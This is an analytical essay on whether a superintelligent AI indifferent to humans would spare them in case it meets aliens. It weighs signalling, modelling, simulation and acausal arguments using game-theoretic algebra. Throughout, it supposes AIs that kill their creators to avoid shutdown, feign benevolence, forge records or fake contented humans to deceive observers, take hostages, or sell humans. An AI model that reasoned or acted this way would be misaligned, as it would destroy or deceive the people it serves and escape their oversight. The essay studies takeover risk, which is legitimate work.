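# Would an expanding AI keep humans alive in case it meets aliens?

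## The question and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans at every task that matters for achieving its goals. Much of the writing on the dangers of AI concerns a superintelligence with goals its makers never intended, and a good deal of that writing treats human extinction as the likely result. Such an AI would probably spread through space, where it might meet aliens. A few writers argue that if it expected to meet them, it could have a selfish reason to keep humans alive. The aliens might treat the AI better if it had treated its makers decently, or living humans might help it work out what the aliens were like.

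The argument concerns an indifferent AI, meaning a superintelligence whose goals give human lives no positive or negative weight. An AI that cared about people even slightly might spare them for that reason alone, whether or not it expected to meet aliens.

### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

An AI can be intelligent without being kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, made the usual argument for this in a list of propositions, which Caplan (2016), an economist sceptical of the danger, reprinted and answered one by one. Yudkowsky holds that intelligence can serve more or less any goal and that an AI does not have to hate people to hurt them. The stock example is a paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It could make paperclips from the atoms in human bodies, so it forgoes some paperclips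 for every person it leaves alive. Caplan conceded at least that AIs are not "automatically nice".

An expanding AI's demand for sunlight is a bigger threat to people than its demand for the atoms in their bodies. If it surrounded the sun with energy collectors, the Earth would freeze, even if the AI had no intention of harming anyone. Although space holds vastly more energy than the Earth does, the AI could still gain by taking both the asteroids and the biosphere, as long as each yielded more energy than it took to collect. The AI also has some reason to hurry, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, and a slower start means it can reach fewer of them.

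An AI might also kill humans out of fear. People who have built one superintelligence can build another, which might be a serious rival even if its makers are not. In *Message to Any Future AI*, a long text addressed to AIs, Alexey Turchin (2021) treats fear as the stronger motive early on. He estimates that for a "Young AI", one that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent, a shutdown would be a billion times worse than going without human atoms. He also thinks that killing is a bad way to deal with the fear. An attempt at mass killing would provoke the kind of resistance that gets an AI switched off, and an AI that had built its own industry beyond the reach of human weapons would no longer need to worry about them. This argument applies better to weapons than to rival AIs, because survivors can go on building AIs unless someone stops them, and stopping them adds to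 the resources needed to keep them alive.

*The Problem*, a document that urges governments to act against these dangers, states with little qualification that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding and methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. The alien arguments are attempts to find a reason this default outcome might not occur.

### Why a low price is not enough

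Instrumental value is the worth something has as a means to an agent's other goals. Money, for example, has instrumental value for nearly everyone. Humans could have only this kind of value to an AI that is indifferent to them.

If humans bring an AI nothing at all, and it cares only about paperclips, it will use even the tiny share of resources needed to spare them to make more paperclips. Great wealth would therefore not lead it to let humanity be, though people often feel that it would. The share may indeed be tiny. Turchin (2017), in *Message to Any Future AI*, an earlier version of the same text, put the value of humanity's atoms to an AI below "10E-11", presumably as a share of everything the AI could use. That figure leaves out the sunlight. When cars arrived, the number of horses fell steeply, and many of the horses still around are there because some people enjoy having them, a reason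 an indifferent AI would not have for keeping humans.

If keeping humans alive takes almost none of an AI's resources, then almost any use for them would justify it, even a use that will probably never come up. Writers disagree about whether such a use exists. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the prospects of humans living under superintelligent AIs, flatly states that such AIs, once technologically mature, have no instrumental use for humanity's future. The writers who bring in aliens think the possibility of meeting them gives AIs a use for humans.

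### Two uses for humans

In the signalling argument, humans are evidence of the AI's good conduct. An AI that meets an alien civilization will want the aliens to cooperate with it, or at least not to attack, and the aliens will have to guess how it behaves toward others. They would naturally look at how it treated its creators, especially since its creators ended up far weaker than the AI. Chakrabarti (2025), in an open letter to future AIs, describes this in terms of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do well by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Aliens might be more willing to cooperate with an AI that has a record of treating humans well, and Chakrabarti thinks that even a small chance of such a meeting justifies the modest resources needed to keep humanity going.

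In the modelling argument, humans are useful to the AI as a source of knowledge about aliens. Aliens, or the creators of any alien AI, presumably evolved, and humans are the only technological species that an AI from Earth can study closely. Turchin suggests that an AI may want to simulate the human past to estimate what kinds of alien AI exist in space, and that this may be harder if it destroyed humans early on. He adds that the AI could keep some humans as an asset, so that it could trade information about them to aliens.

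Both arguments differ from the more familiar economic claim that an AI would gain more from trading with people than from killing them. The post *Wanted the AIs will need humans arguments*, on the forum LessWrong, made this distinction by asking for cases in which the AI would lose something essentially irreplaceable if humanity died. A commenter pointed out that an AI could need humans without the outcome being good for them. This warning applies more strongly to the modelling argument, because a laboratory animal is useful to science whether or not it is happy, whereas a signal of good conduct presumably requires that the humans be doing reasonably well.

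### Where the arguments come from

Most of this literature consists of forum posts and open letters. Commenters on LessWrong made the modelling argument in 2010 and again in 2012, the second time in answer to the request for examples. Turchin dated version 0.7 of the message to future AIs 25 November 2017 and had reached version 0.79 by September 2021. In 2023 James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller wrote an open letter asking a future superintelligence to spare humanity, and gave the signalling argument as one of their reasons. Chakrabarti revised that letter in April 2025 and added that humans are useful data about evolved species. In November 2025 *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* (Miller and avturchin, 2025; avturchin is Turchin's forum handle) proposed that people broadcast a message asking aliens to treat an AI better if it has treated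 its creators well. By 2026 the discussion had reached how the AI's own theory of rational choice changes the incentive.

Several of these texts are addressed to the AI itself, by people who want to survive. A commenter on Turchin's 2017 version objected that an AI should discount arguments from people with such an obvious stake in the answer. Turchin replied that a strong interest in a conclusion can also help a person find good arguments for it, and that some of his points, such as offers of a deal, do not depend on the motives of whoever makes them. That reply is fair, and a motive does not refute an argument. But Turchin's message collects around forty arguments for a single conclusion, which makes it a poor guide to how the considerations balance out, so it is better to examine the arguments separately.

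### What has to be true

For either argument to save anyone, five things have to hold together.

1. An encounter happens: physical or signal contact between the AI's territory and an alien civilization.
2. Humans make some difference to what one side knows. In the signalling argument the aliens learn how the AI treated them; in the modelling argument the AI learns something from them about aliens.
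3. This knowledge changes how the encounter turns out, and changes it in the AI's favour.
4. Nothing cheaper than living humans does the same job.
5. The gain, after allowing for the chance that it never arrives, exceeds the cost.

The plausibility of an encounter with aliens depends largely on how common grabby civilizations are. These civilizations expand steadily, visibly change the space they hold, and stop others from arising there. The other steps in the argument depend on what aliens can observe, what they care about, and how much a superintelligence could still learn from living people that it could not learn from records of them.

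A little algebra shows how the links fit together. Let $p$ be the probability of an encounter. Let $G_h$ be the average improvement in the encounter, by the AI's own lights, if it has kept living humans, and let $G_s$ be the improvement it would get from the best cheap substitute, such as stored records or a convincing fake. Let $C_h$ and $C_s$ be what the humans and the substitute cost. Then living humans are the better buy only if

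$$p\,(G_h - G_s) > C_h - C_s.$$

Suppose that keeping humans alive takes one part in a hundred billion more of the AI's resources than the substitute does, and that the chance of an encounter is one in a hundred. Then humans need to improve the outcome of an encounter by only a billionth of everything the AI has, compared with the substitute. The argument appeals to people because the required benefit is so small. If the extra share is one part in a million, the required benefit rises to one part in ten thousand, which is still not much. Turchin uses the one-in-a-million figure for an AI that spends part of its resources on imitating a benevolent one, and asserts that this would raise its chance of survival by more than a millionth. He notes that for an AI that ran a whole galaxy, a millionth would be the energy of 100,000 stars.

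But if the substitute is just as good as humans, $G_h - G_s$ is zero, and so is the left side of the inequality. The inequality then fails however many aliens there are, even if keeping humans requires almost nothing. This makes the fourth link different from the first, because a perfect substitute eliminates the benefit, while a low chance of an encounter only shrinks it. A smaller benefit can still justify keeping humans if doing so requires little enough.

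The third link also has a problem, because the effect could run the wrong way. Some aliens might see an AI that keeps its creators alive as soft, or see the humans as a potential threat. Turchin considers a general version of this objection. His arguments resemble Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an enormous payoff is supposed to settle what to do, but for each small chance that sparing humans helps the AI, there may be an equal chance that it hurts. He replies that an AI can later reverse a decision to spare humanity but cannot easily undo an extermination. This is a decent reason for an uncertain AI to wait, but a much weaker reason to keep waiting once it has thought the matter through, which a superintelligence might do quickly.

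### Causal arguments and their neighbours

The signalling and modelling arguments above are causal. They rest on the claim that sparing humans would lead to a better result for the AI in a real encounter with aliens. Two other types of argument support a similar conclusion for different reasons, and the same texts often contain all of these arguments.

One family of arguments concerns simulations. An AI that is about to kill everyone might wonder whether its world is a computer simulation that someone is running to see what it does. Turchin credits the most explicit version to Rolf Nelson, who proposed in 2007 that people publicly promise that, if they manage to build a friendly AI, they will have it simulate hostile ones and turn off any that destroy their simulated humans. A hostile AI could then never be quite sure that it was not in the test. If this argument works, it works even in a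 universe without aliens.

The last group of ideas concerns correlated decisions. There might be an AI in a galaxy so remote that no signal can ever pass between it and the AI from Earth, so nothing that happens to humans can affect it. But if the two AIs reason in the same way, they will probably make the same decision about their creators. Some philosophers think this gives each AI a reason to choose the policy it would like both to follow. People call such bargains acausal because neither party has any influence on the other.

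How much weight an AI gives to such correlations depends on its decision theory, its rule for choosing among actions. An agent following causal decision theory picks the action with the best expected effects. One following evidential decision theory picks the action it would most like to learn it had taken. One following functional decision theory chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in other agents.

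A purely causal reasoner has the weakest incentive to spare humans. It will keep them alive if it thinks their survival could lead to something it wants, such as peace with the aliens it meets, and otherwise has no reason to. An evidential reasoner might spare or kill them. Sparing its creators might be evidence that it will fare well among other civilizations, but so might killing them, if ruthless AIs are the ones that tend to survive. A functional reasoner has the strongest incentive, at least if it would prefer a universe of AIs that cooperate, because if it shows restraint, so will every AI that thinks as it does.

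The causal arguments also apply to AIs that don't follow causal decision theory. AIs that follow evidential or functional decision theory still care about what their actions cause, and help from grateful aliens would be just as useful to them. Their theories also let them count further considerations, which may favor sparing humans or not. The purely causal reasoner is the hard case because, if sparing humans never brings any real benefit, it has no other considerations to count.

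In practice, writers mix the families. Chakrabarti moves in one sentence from aliens who come to trust an AI to what that AI's conduct reveals about other powerful agents like it. Turchin discusses aliens who might judge an AI by its treatment of humans in a chapter on acausal deals, even though aliens who observe the AI and respond to it would affect it causally. He separately considers the possibility that aliens are already here and watching, which he gives a probability below one per cent. He likens this to life in a simulation, since in both cases an unseen party may punish the AI for what it does. But these watchers could also affect the AI causally, so a causal reasoner would treat them as an encounter that had already begun and would have to worry about them before leaving the solar system.

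## Why aliens might favour an AI that spared its creators

Aliens could have either of two reasons to go easier on an AI that spared humans. They might treat its past conduct as evidence of how it will treat them, even if they don't care about humans. Sparing humans would not be useful evidence, though, if every AI would do it. Alternatively, they might care what happens to creators, and reward or punish the AI accordingly. They would then be glad to find humans alive, whatever the AI's motive for keeping them.

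### What the aliens might infer

According to the 2023 open letter to a future superintelligence and Chakrabarti's revision of it, a record of treating humans well should help the AI escape prisoner's dilemmas with aliens. The 2023 letter also says that an AI that kills people and takes everything they own might look like a poor trading partner to any powerful agent that owns property.

The letter also suggests that humans could act as ambassadors and tell aliens that the AI respects biological life. The strength of this evidence depends on how freely the ambassadors can speak. If the AI controls what they say, aliens should ignore their praise, because an AI that mistreated humans could make them say the same thing. If they are free to complain, letting them talk is riskier for an AI that treats them badly than for one that treats them well, so its willingness to do so is some evidence of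 good treatment. Free ambassadors are therefore better evidence than humans who are merely alive, provided that the AI has not manipulated their beliefs to suit itself.

Aliens could also judge the AI's competence by how it treated its creators. Keeping them alive for a very long time would show some restraint, an ability to plan ahead, and tolerance of a weaker party. If the AI killed them, it may be unable to undo this, and aliens might see it as a ruthless maximizer and exclude it from alliances and trade. Even an AI that doesn't know whether aliens exist could keep humans alive in case it meets some who ask what happened to its creators. It might have more direct ways to win trust, such as letting the aliens inspect its mind, but this would also show them where to attack.

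### When a costly act is informative

However, an indifferent AI would do all this only to make a good impression, and aliens would know that. Economists and biologists have a theory of when observers should trust such behaviour anyway.

The economist Michael Spence set out the theory of costly signalling for job applicants in 1973. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, and anyone can claim to be able. *Costly Signalling in DAOs* (2024), which applies the theory to organizations that run on blockchains, explains that a degree works as a signal if people without the ability would find it not worth getting. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi gave a similar account of traits that seem to make an animal less fit, such as the peacock's tail. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) states that, in general, an act can separate two types of agent only if it is a net gain for one type and a net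 loss for the other. The honest agent doesn't have to suffer, as long as a faker would lose by copying it.

In symbols, suppose there are high types $H$ and low types $L$, and everyone would rather have a high type as a partner. Write $V(L,H)$ for what a low type gets from a high partner, $V(L,L)$ for what it gets from a low one, and so on, and let $K$ be the cost of the signal. Only high types will send it if

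$$V(H,H) - K > V(H,L) \quad \text{and} \quad V(L,H) - K < V(L,L).$$

The key condition is the second inequality, which requires $K$ to be larger than what a low type would gain by passing for a high one. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) also derives this rule in its model. *Conflicts, Assortative Matching, and the Evolution of Signaling Norms* (2021) adds that in this equilibrium high types send the signal even when low types are very rare. A trustworthy AI in such a world could not skip the signal by relying on the good reputation of AIs in general.

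### Patience without kindness

Suppose that sparing humans takes 1 unit of an AI's resources now, and that the aliens' trust will be worth 100 units when they meet. One AI values that later gain at half its face value, or 50 units today, so it spares humans. Another values it at a thousandth of its face value, or 0.1 units, so it doesn't spare them. Aliens who know these numbers and find living humans can infer that they have met the first AI.

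So the signal works, but neither AI cares about humans in the slightest. They differ only in how much weight they give to the distant future. The aliens have learned that the AI is patient, and they have learned nothing about whether it is kind. (How heavily a real superintelligence would discount a gain that might be a billion years off is another matter.)

Aliens might reasonably settle for an AI that is merely patient, up to a point. Suppose the two sides play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 per round if both cooperate. A side that cheats gets 5 that round, but cooperation then collapses and both get 1 per round. If an agent values each round at $\delta$ times the one before, keeping the deal is worth $3/(1-\delta)$ to it and cheating is worth $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$, so it keeps the deal if $\delta$ is at least one half. An impatient AI will break any treaty if it can profit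 quickly by doing so, which gives aliens good reason to want to know how patient an AI is.

This calculation assumes that the rounds continue and that a cheated party can still hit back. If the AI could wipe the aliens out in one blow, there would be no later rounds, and patience would just make it better at waiting for the right moment. A third AI might be as patient as the one that spares humans but plan to use the aliens' trust to betray them. If betrayal brings it another 50 units on top of the 100, it values the prospect at 75 today and has even more reason to keep humans alive. To deter this traitor from imitating it, an honest AI would have to give up more than 75 units for humans, but the aliens' trust is worth only 50 to the honest AI. The aliens therefore can't use generosity toward humans to distinguish an honest AI from the traitor, which is the one they most need to identify.

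The surviving humans would also give the aliens less new evidence of the AI's patience than the worked example suggests. An AI that meets aliens far from Earth has presumably spent a very long time sending out probes that took years or centuries to return the resources put into them, which is already decent evidence of patience. That evidence isn't conclusive, because a probe starts to bring a return when it reaches the next star, while an encounter with aliens may lie much further ahead.

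Political scientists have studied a closer analogue, in which two states both prefer peace but neither can be sure that the other does. Some think that states in this position have to assume the worst. Others think that a peaceful state can always find a concession large enough to be credible but small enough to risk. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested a well-known model of this problem, developed by Andrew Kydd, in the laboratory. In Kydd's model, reassurance works when trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to achieve mutual cooperation. Kydd applied the model to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

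Sparing humans is an odd way to reassure aliens by this standard, because the AI gives something up without becoming more vulnerable to them. To show that it had no plans to attack, an AI could leave a border undefended or hand over something it would need in a war. Either step would directly address what the aliens are worried about, and the AI could wait to take it until it knew that aliens existed.

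### If sparing humans is nearly free

The case for sparing humans usually rests on how few resources it would take. A commenter on the forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* guessed that an AI would gain only between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion more resources by killing everyone. Turchin, in the comments on the 2023 letter, estimated that sparing humans would take roughly $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-20}$ of a galaxy-scale AI's resources.

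These figures suggest that an AI would need few resources to spare humans, but this also makes sparing them a weaker signal to aliens. If sparing humans uses 0.01 units in the worked example instead of 1, even the impatient AI, which values the aliens' trust at 0.1, gains by doing it. Both AIs then spare humans, so aliens who find humans alive learn nothing about which of the two they have met. Economists call this pooling.

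The same problem arises without any numbers. The argument is meant to persuade an AI that doesn't care about humans. If it succeeds, indifferent AIs will keep their creators alive just as caring ones do, and sensible aliens will stop treating living creators as a sign of a caring AI. The more indifferent AIs the argument persuades, the less aliens can infer and the less reason they have to be generous, so the 100 units in the example would shrink too.

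Humans could still survive under pooling. If every AI spares its creators because doing so takes few resources, an AI that killed them would stand out, even though sparing them earns no credit. An AI might spare humans just to avoid standing out. This works only if aliens would think worse of an AI for killing its creators, and they might not. They could suppose that the AI killed its creators early on, when it was weak and they could still have switched it off, and that the killing is poor evidence of how it behaves now that it is strong.

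A trustworthy AI could also try to stand out by giving humans a galaxy instead of a planet, just as donating half a fortune proves more than donating a sliver of it for publicity. In the example, giving up anything between 0.1 and 50 units would distinguish the patient AI from the impatient one, and a sensible AI would choose a figure just above 0.1. But the AI would then have to give up enough to deter imitators, so we can no longer assume that a billionth of what it owns would be enough. Even the larger gift would not deter a patient traitor.

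Cost may not be the only thing that makes a signal informative, at least among people. LEVYNA, a Czech research laboratory, reports three experiments with more than 2,200 participants on how people signal that they intend to cooperate. Under time pressure, expensive signals separated cooperators from selfish participants more clearly, but did not consistently predict who would cooperate later. When participants had time to think, cooperators were more likely to choose cheap signals, and these predicted later cooperation more reliably. It would be rash to apply this result to an indifferent AI that has calculated the value of every gesture in advance, because it lacks the general disposition that a person's small gestures can reveal.

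### Kindness to the weak and dealings with equals

People who are decent to waiters and animals are often decent to their colleagues too, so it seems natural to judge an AI by how it treats creatures at its mercy. A commenter on the 2023 letter objected that this link need not hold for AIs, which could easily be nice to humans who offer nothing in return without cooperating with a superintelligent trading partner, or the reverse. The commenter added that AIs would want the signal that used the fewest resources, and would have no reason to keep their creators as a signal if they could prove their intentions to each other mathematically with a trivial amount of computation.

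The objection seems right about indifferent AIs. Such an AI cooperates with equals because it benefits from doing so, and it would benefit however it treated humans. The objection is weaker if aliens don't know the AI is indifferent. If some AIs in space are kind to everyone and others are ruthless to everyone, aliens can learn something about which type an AI is from how it treated its creators. But the pooling problem returns once ruthless AIs realise this and spare their creators too.

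Differences in strength between the AI and the aliens further weaken the case for sparing humans. Aliens much weaker than the AI are in roughly the position humans were in, so its treatment of humans is highly relevant to them, but the AI has little to fear from them and not much to gain from their goodwill. The AI needs to impress aliens who are as strong as it is or stronger, and they have the least reason to care how it behaves toward the helpless. Sparing humans is most likely to win favour with aliens in between, who are strong enough to be worth courting now and worry that they may fall behind later.

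Turchin instead hoped, in the same exchange, that preserving one's creators would be a Nash equilibrium among many paperclip maximizers, meaning that no single AI could gain by abandoning the practice while the others kept to it. Each would keep its creators alive to show the others that it was not a cheat and was worth having as a partner, so the AIs would need to share this convention but would not need to be kind.

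Such an equilibrium is possible. Leave aside cheaper substitutes for living humans, and add to the earlier inequality the chance $q$ that the aliens in an encounter reward AIs for sparing their creators. With a reward $G$ and a cost $C$, sparing humans pays if

$$p\,q\,G > C.$$

If everyone follows the convention, $q$ is one, and if $C$ is low enough, no AI has an incentive to break it. This can hold even if few follow the convention. If $C$ is one part in ten billion of the AI's resources, the chance of an encounter is one in a hundred, and the reward is worth one per cent of those resources, $q$ need only exceed one in a million.

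But in another equilibrium, every AI kills its creators and none cares what the others did. There $q$ is zero, and an AI gains nothing by sparing its creators. Turchin gives little reason to expect the friendly pattern over this one. He suggests that benevolence is a Schelling point, an option that parties settle on without communicating because it stands out. The commenter thought this misused the idea, and it seems to. Schelling points help agents who want to coordinate choose among options, but a paperclip maximizer doesn't choose its goal in order to coordinate with anyone. AIs could still choose a convention about creators that way, but a convention of leaving each other's territory alone stands out at least as much and wouldn't protect humans.

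The convention also needs enforcers. When two AIs meet, one may have killed its creators a billion years earlier. If the other refuses to deal with it, that AI gives up profitable trade and brings nobody back. It would refuse only if it expected others to punish it for trading with the offender, or if it had some way of binding itself in advance. Conventions like this exist among people, who meet often and gossip, but AIs that decide their creators' fate before they have met anyone else are in a much worse position to start one.

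Turchin estimated that letters of this kind had a one to ten per cent chance of working, which he thought was worth the small effort of writing them. The commenter put the chance at zero, to the nearest per cent.

### Aliens who care about creators

The problems with signalling do not matter to aliens who simply want creators to live, because these aliens do not have to infer anything about the AI's character. They need not mind if it kept humans alive purely for its own benefit.

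In the simplest case, friendly aliens might pay an AI for the people it had kept, then give them somewhere to live. A paperclip maximizer would want payment in paperclips, or in matter and energy it could turn into them. Whether it keeps any humans for this trade depends on how much the aliens would pay and how likely it is to meet them. Even compassionate aliens might not pay much, because they may have many other good causes to spend on, and helping someone on the border of a hostile AI's territory may cost more than helping someone elsewhere.

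Another difficulty is that the AI could scan people's brains before killing everyone, then sell the scans to any aliens it met. The aliens might gladly buy them. Nate Soares, a researcher who expects misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, stresses that humanity would not have struck any bargain with the AI in this case. Humans would have died, and whatever happened to them afterwards would depend on the aliens' kindness and competence.

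If aliens will pay an AI well for its creators, the AI can demand more by threatening to kill them. Paying such ransoms gives every AI within reach a reason to take hostages, so even compassionate aliens might refuse. They could try to reward good treatment and ignore threats, but it is hard to say whether an indifferent AI that keeps humans alive only as long as it expects payment is treating them well or threatening them.

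Other aliens might punish an AI that exterminated its creators. The 2023 letter describes powerful biological aliens who want civilizations like humanity to be able to arise, and who would intervene if an AI began turning living worlds into paperclips. It adds that life on Earth might share an origin with life elsewhere, if microbes spread from one ancient planet to several others, and that distant relatives of humanity might resent its extermination. The kinship argument is weak, because humans are related to every bacterium on Earth and feel no loyalty to them for that reason. Aliens whose last common ancestor with humans was a microbe might feel more sympathy for another technological species than humans feel for bacteria, but they could feel the same sympathy without any shared ancestry.

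Punishment is also a more doubtful motive than payment, because a sale leaves both sides better off, while an attack on a large, established AI could ruin the attacker. Overwhelmingly strong aliens could attack without much risk, and any who were already close to Earth would threaten the AI from the outset. Evenly matched aliens would suffer heavy losses for little gain by avenging a species that died out long ago. Refusing to trade would harm them less, so an AI that wanted to hedge should probably take that possibility more seriously than a war.

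### The cosmic host

Aliens might act together. In the draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", an entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. Its members could be civilizations the size of galaxies, superintelligences, simulators or gods. They might have norms, as clubs and nations do, either because advanced minds tend toward similar values or because they have found ways to coordinate. Newcomers would then have both moral and self-interested reasons to comply. Bostrom thinks humans should try to build a superintelligence that becomes a good cosmic citizen, one that cooperates and respects the host's preferences.

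The host seems to give the case for sparing humans what it needs, a standing authority that could disapprove of AIs that kill their makers. But a causal argument can count only the members that an AI from Earth could meet, and much of Bostrom's evidence for the host doesn't concern them. He relies on the simulation hypothesis, an infinite or enormous universe, and theories of many universes. About the observable universe, he says only that it could contain alien civilizations, and that this is arguably not even likely.

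Bostrom also does not claim that the host's norms would protect creators. He suggests that the host may care less about what a new AI wants than about how cooperative it is, which would depend partly on how easily its goals are satisfied. He describes human values as fairly easy to satisfy in this sense, since people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one per cent chance of a hundred. An AI that always wants more would be a worse neighbour, so if failed attempts to align AIs tend to produce such AIs, the host may prefer that humans succeed. But Bostrom also considers a host that consists mostly of AIs from failed attempts. If such failures generally lead to the same goal, that host might prefer another failure, because the new AI would share its members' goal.

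Keeping humans alive and leaving their planet's sunlight intact would at least show that the AI had left some resources unused. But this would be weak evidence that it wants few resources if it had taken every other star it could reach. Aliens would learn far more from the size of the AI's territory and from how it acted when it reached someone else's border.

Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, gives a reason to expect advanced aliens to be cooperative. (The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why people see no aliens when they seem to have so many places to arise.) In his example, hunter-gatherers have luck that varies from day to day. One who shares a big catch gives up little, because one person can only eat so much, and may survive a later bad spell when others return the favour. Selfish foragers die in their bad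 spells. Vallstrom argues that superintelligent AIs would face the same evolutionary pressure, and that cooperation gets easier as agents grow richer and each extra resource benefits them less.

He uses a strict definition of diminishing returns, under which a benefit $f(x)$ from resources $x$ must grow no faster than $x^{1/n}$ for every whole number $n$. The logarithm meets this definition, and he cites studies in which people's well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of their income. An agent with logarithmic benefits gains as much by going from a thousandth of a galaxy to a whole one as by going from one galaxy to a thousand. It therefore loses little by being generous and has little reason to conquer a second galaxy.

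A paperclip maximizer's benefit, by contrast, is proportional to its resources, so going from one galaxy to a thousand is worth a thousand times as much to it as going from a thousandth of a galaxy to one. Vallstrom would have to show that such AIs lose out to more easily satisfied ones, which requires rivals that meet and compete. An AI that takes over its own region without opposition faces no such pressure until it first meets a rival, by which time its creators may be long dead. The foragers' example also involves sharing with someone who may return the favour, which humans could not do for a superintelligence.

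Even if Vallstrom is right about what advanced AIs are like, his aliens would do little to protect humanity. He thinks they would gain almost nothing from contacting us. They would probably help another old society if it asked and helping took little effort, but they wouldn't intervene everywhere, and he points out that nobody would blame them for failing to save the dinosaurs. Being satisfied with what they have may make these aliens kinder, but it also means they rarely expand, so an AI from Earth would rarely meet them and would have less reason to take them into account.

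### Who the aliens might be

An evolved species that still runs its own affairs has reason to care what happened on Earth. It has built AIs or may soon do so, and an AI that killed its makers would have done what it most fears from its own. The species might also sympathize with humans as fellow creatures who had to struggle to develop. But it would presumably consider how the surviving humans live. If the AI kept them in cramped conditions at bare subsistence, they could seem like prisoners, and the AI might be worse off than if it had no humans to show. Some species might disapprove of humans, perhaps because of how humans treat other animals, and give the AI no credit for preserving them.

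The alien party most likely to favour an AI that spared its creators is probably another AI, one that is loyal to its own makers. It could be as strong as the AI from Earth and still care about the fate of creators, because it has some to protect. It would want to know what might happen to them if the AI from Earth ever became the stronger of the two, and a planet of thriving humans would be weak evidence that they would be treated well. It might even wrongly conclude that the AI from Earth was loyal too, and offer terms designed to please humans. An indifferent AI could accept those terms and trade them for something it wanted, although it would be in a difficult position if the mistake were discovered. However, people usually worry about an indifferent AI because they think a loyal one is very hard to build, and if they are right, few species are likely to have built one.

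If the other AI killed its own makers, it knows first-hand that an AI can do this and still keep a bargain whenever doing so benefits it, so it won't treat the killing of humans as a sign of bad faith. At best, it would be indifferent to their survival. It might also take their survival as a sign that the AI from Earth still answers to them, and that a deal could fall through if they objected. Since surviving humans could build a rival superintelligence, it might regard them as a danger to both sides and ask the AI from Earth to get rid of them as a condition of peace. If the AI from Earth didn't care about humans, it would have no reason to refuse. If most AIs in space killed their makers, sparing one's creators gains nothing on average and may do some harm.

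A hostile species might attack the AI for sheltering its biological competitors, or try to recruit the humans against the AI, which would have good reason to doubt their loyalty. Cruel aliens might want humans for purposes worse than extinction. They could also offer to buy them, and an AI that cared only about paperclips would sell to the highest bidder.

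## Whether aliens could check how the AI treated its creators

Aliens who want to reward an AI for sparing its creators would have to find out whether it did. Nearly all the evidence would come from the AI. By the time they met, it might have controlled the solar system for millions of years, including every archive, ruin and living human. The aliens might also meet it thousands of light years from Earth, with its territory between them and the planet.

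An AI that had killed almost everyone could show visitors forged records of a happy humanity, or a small population that it had conditioned to look content. It could even pretend to have had different creators. A commenter on the 2023 letter *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* imagined the AI meeting octopus-like aliens who had built a friendly AI. In this scenario, the AI from Earth hides its past, invents a race of tentacled creators that the aliens will find more appealing than humans, and manufactures some of them. Turchin replied that the aliens' AI might be just as capable and could spot the lie, so cheating would be risky and gain little.

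Suppose the aliens think that half of all AIs spare their creators, and that the other half can convincingly fake contented creators nine times out of ten. Seeing contented creators should then raise the aliens' confidence that the AI spared its creators only from 50 to about 53 per cent. If fakes worked one time in a hundred, their confidence should rise to about 99 per cent. If fakes always work, seeing contented creators isn't evidence that the AI spared them, so the aliens have no reason to reward the AI, which therefore has no reason to keep real humans.

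Keeping real humans can still be better than using fakes that *almost* always work, because real humans require so little. The earlier calculation, in which the chance of a reward had to exceed only one in a million, applies here too. If aliens who catch a fake merely withhold the reward, the AI does better with real humans than with fakes that take no resources, as long as the chance of a fake being caught exceeds one in a million.

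Some AIs will have killed their creators early on, out of fear, and can now only fake evidence of having treated them well. Aliens who know this will discount honest evidence too. If nine in ten displays were fakes of this kind, the aliens might reward each display a tenth as much, and keeping humans alive would be better for an AI than faking it only if the chance of catching a fake exceeded one in a hundred thousand. That threshold is still very low, but it's hard to say whether a superintelligence with a million years to prepare would slip up even that often.

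### Signals that left before the AI

The AI cannot alter human radio signals that have already left Earth, because they travel at the speed of light and nothing it sends later can overtake them. Turchin's other reply to the octopus example was that the octopuses may have picked up such signals long before they met the AI.

How far away aliens could do this depends on the signal. *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (2012) explains that television signals leak in roughly all directions, and that a broadcast from twenty years ago is now twenty light years away. Radar is the strongest leakage, but it leaves in narrow beams that miss most of the sky. *Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) calculates how far away instruments that humans have now or are developing could detect Earth's activity. For radio, it assumes an hour of observation with the Square Kilometre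 Array, a giant radio telescope.

| What leaves Earth | Greatest distance for detection (light years) |
|---|---|
| Planetary radar, which astronomers use to study asteroids and planets | 12,000 |
| Transmissions to spacecraft from NASA's Deep Space Network | 65 |
| Nitrogen dioxide pollution in the atmosphere | 5.7 |
| Mobile-phone networks | 4.0 |
| City lights | 0.036 |

The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, just beyond the distance at which the phone networks' leakage could be detected. Leakage also changes with technology. According to *Simulation of the Earth's radio leakage from mobile towers* (2023), earlier work found that military radar and television stations were the most detectable sources, but mobile towers, which barely existed before the 1990s, are a growing part of the total.

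Aliens might have much better receivers than ours. The distance at which a receiver can detect a signal grows with the square root of its sensitivity, so one a million times as sensitive could pick up phone networks from 4,000 light years away. But the waves still have to get there, and the most powerful radar signals have been travelling for only decades.

Human radio signals will also pass quickly. Humans have been sending radio waves into space for about a century, so if an AI took over soon, all of these signals would pass any given star in little more than a century. Aliens would need to be listening then and to keep what they heard, and a species that took up radio astronomy a million years later would find nothing.

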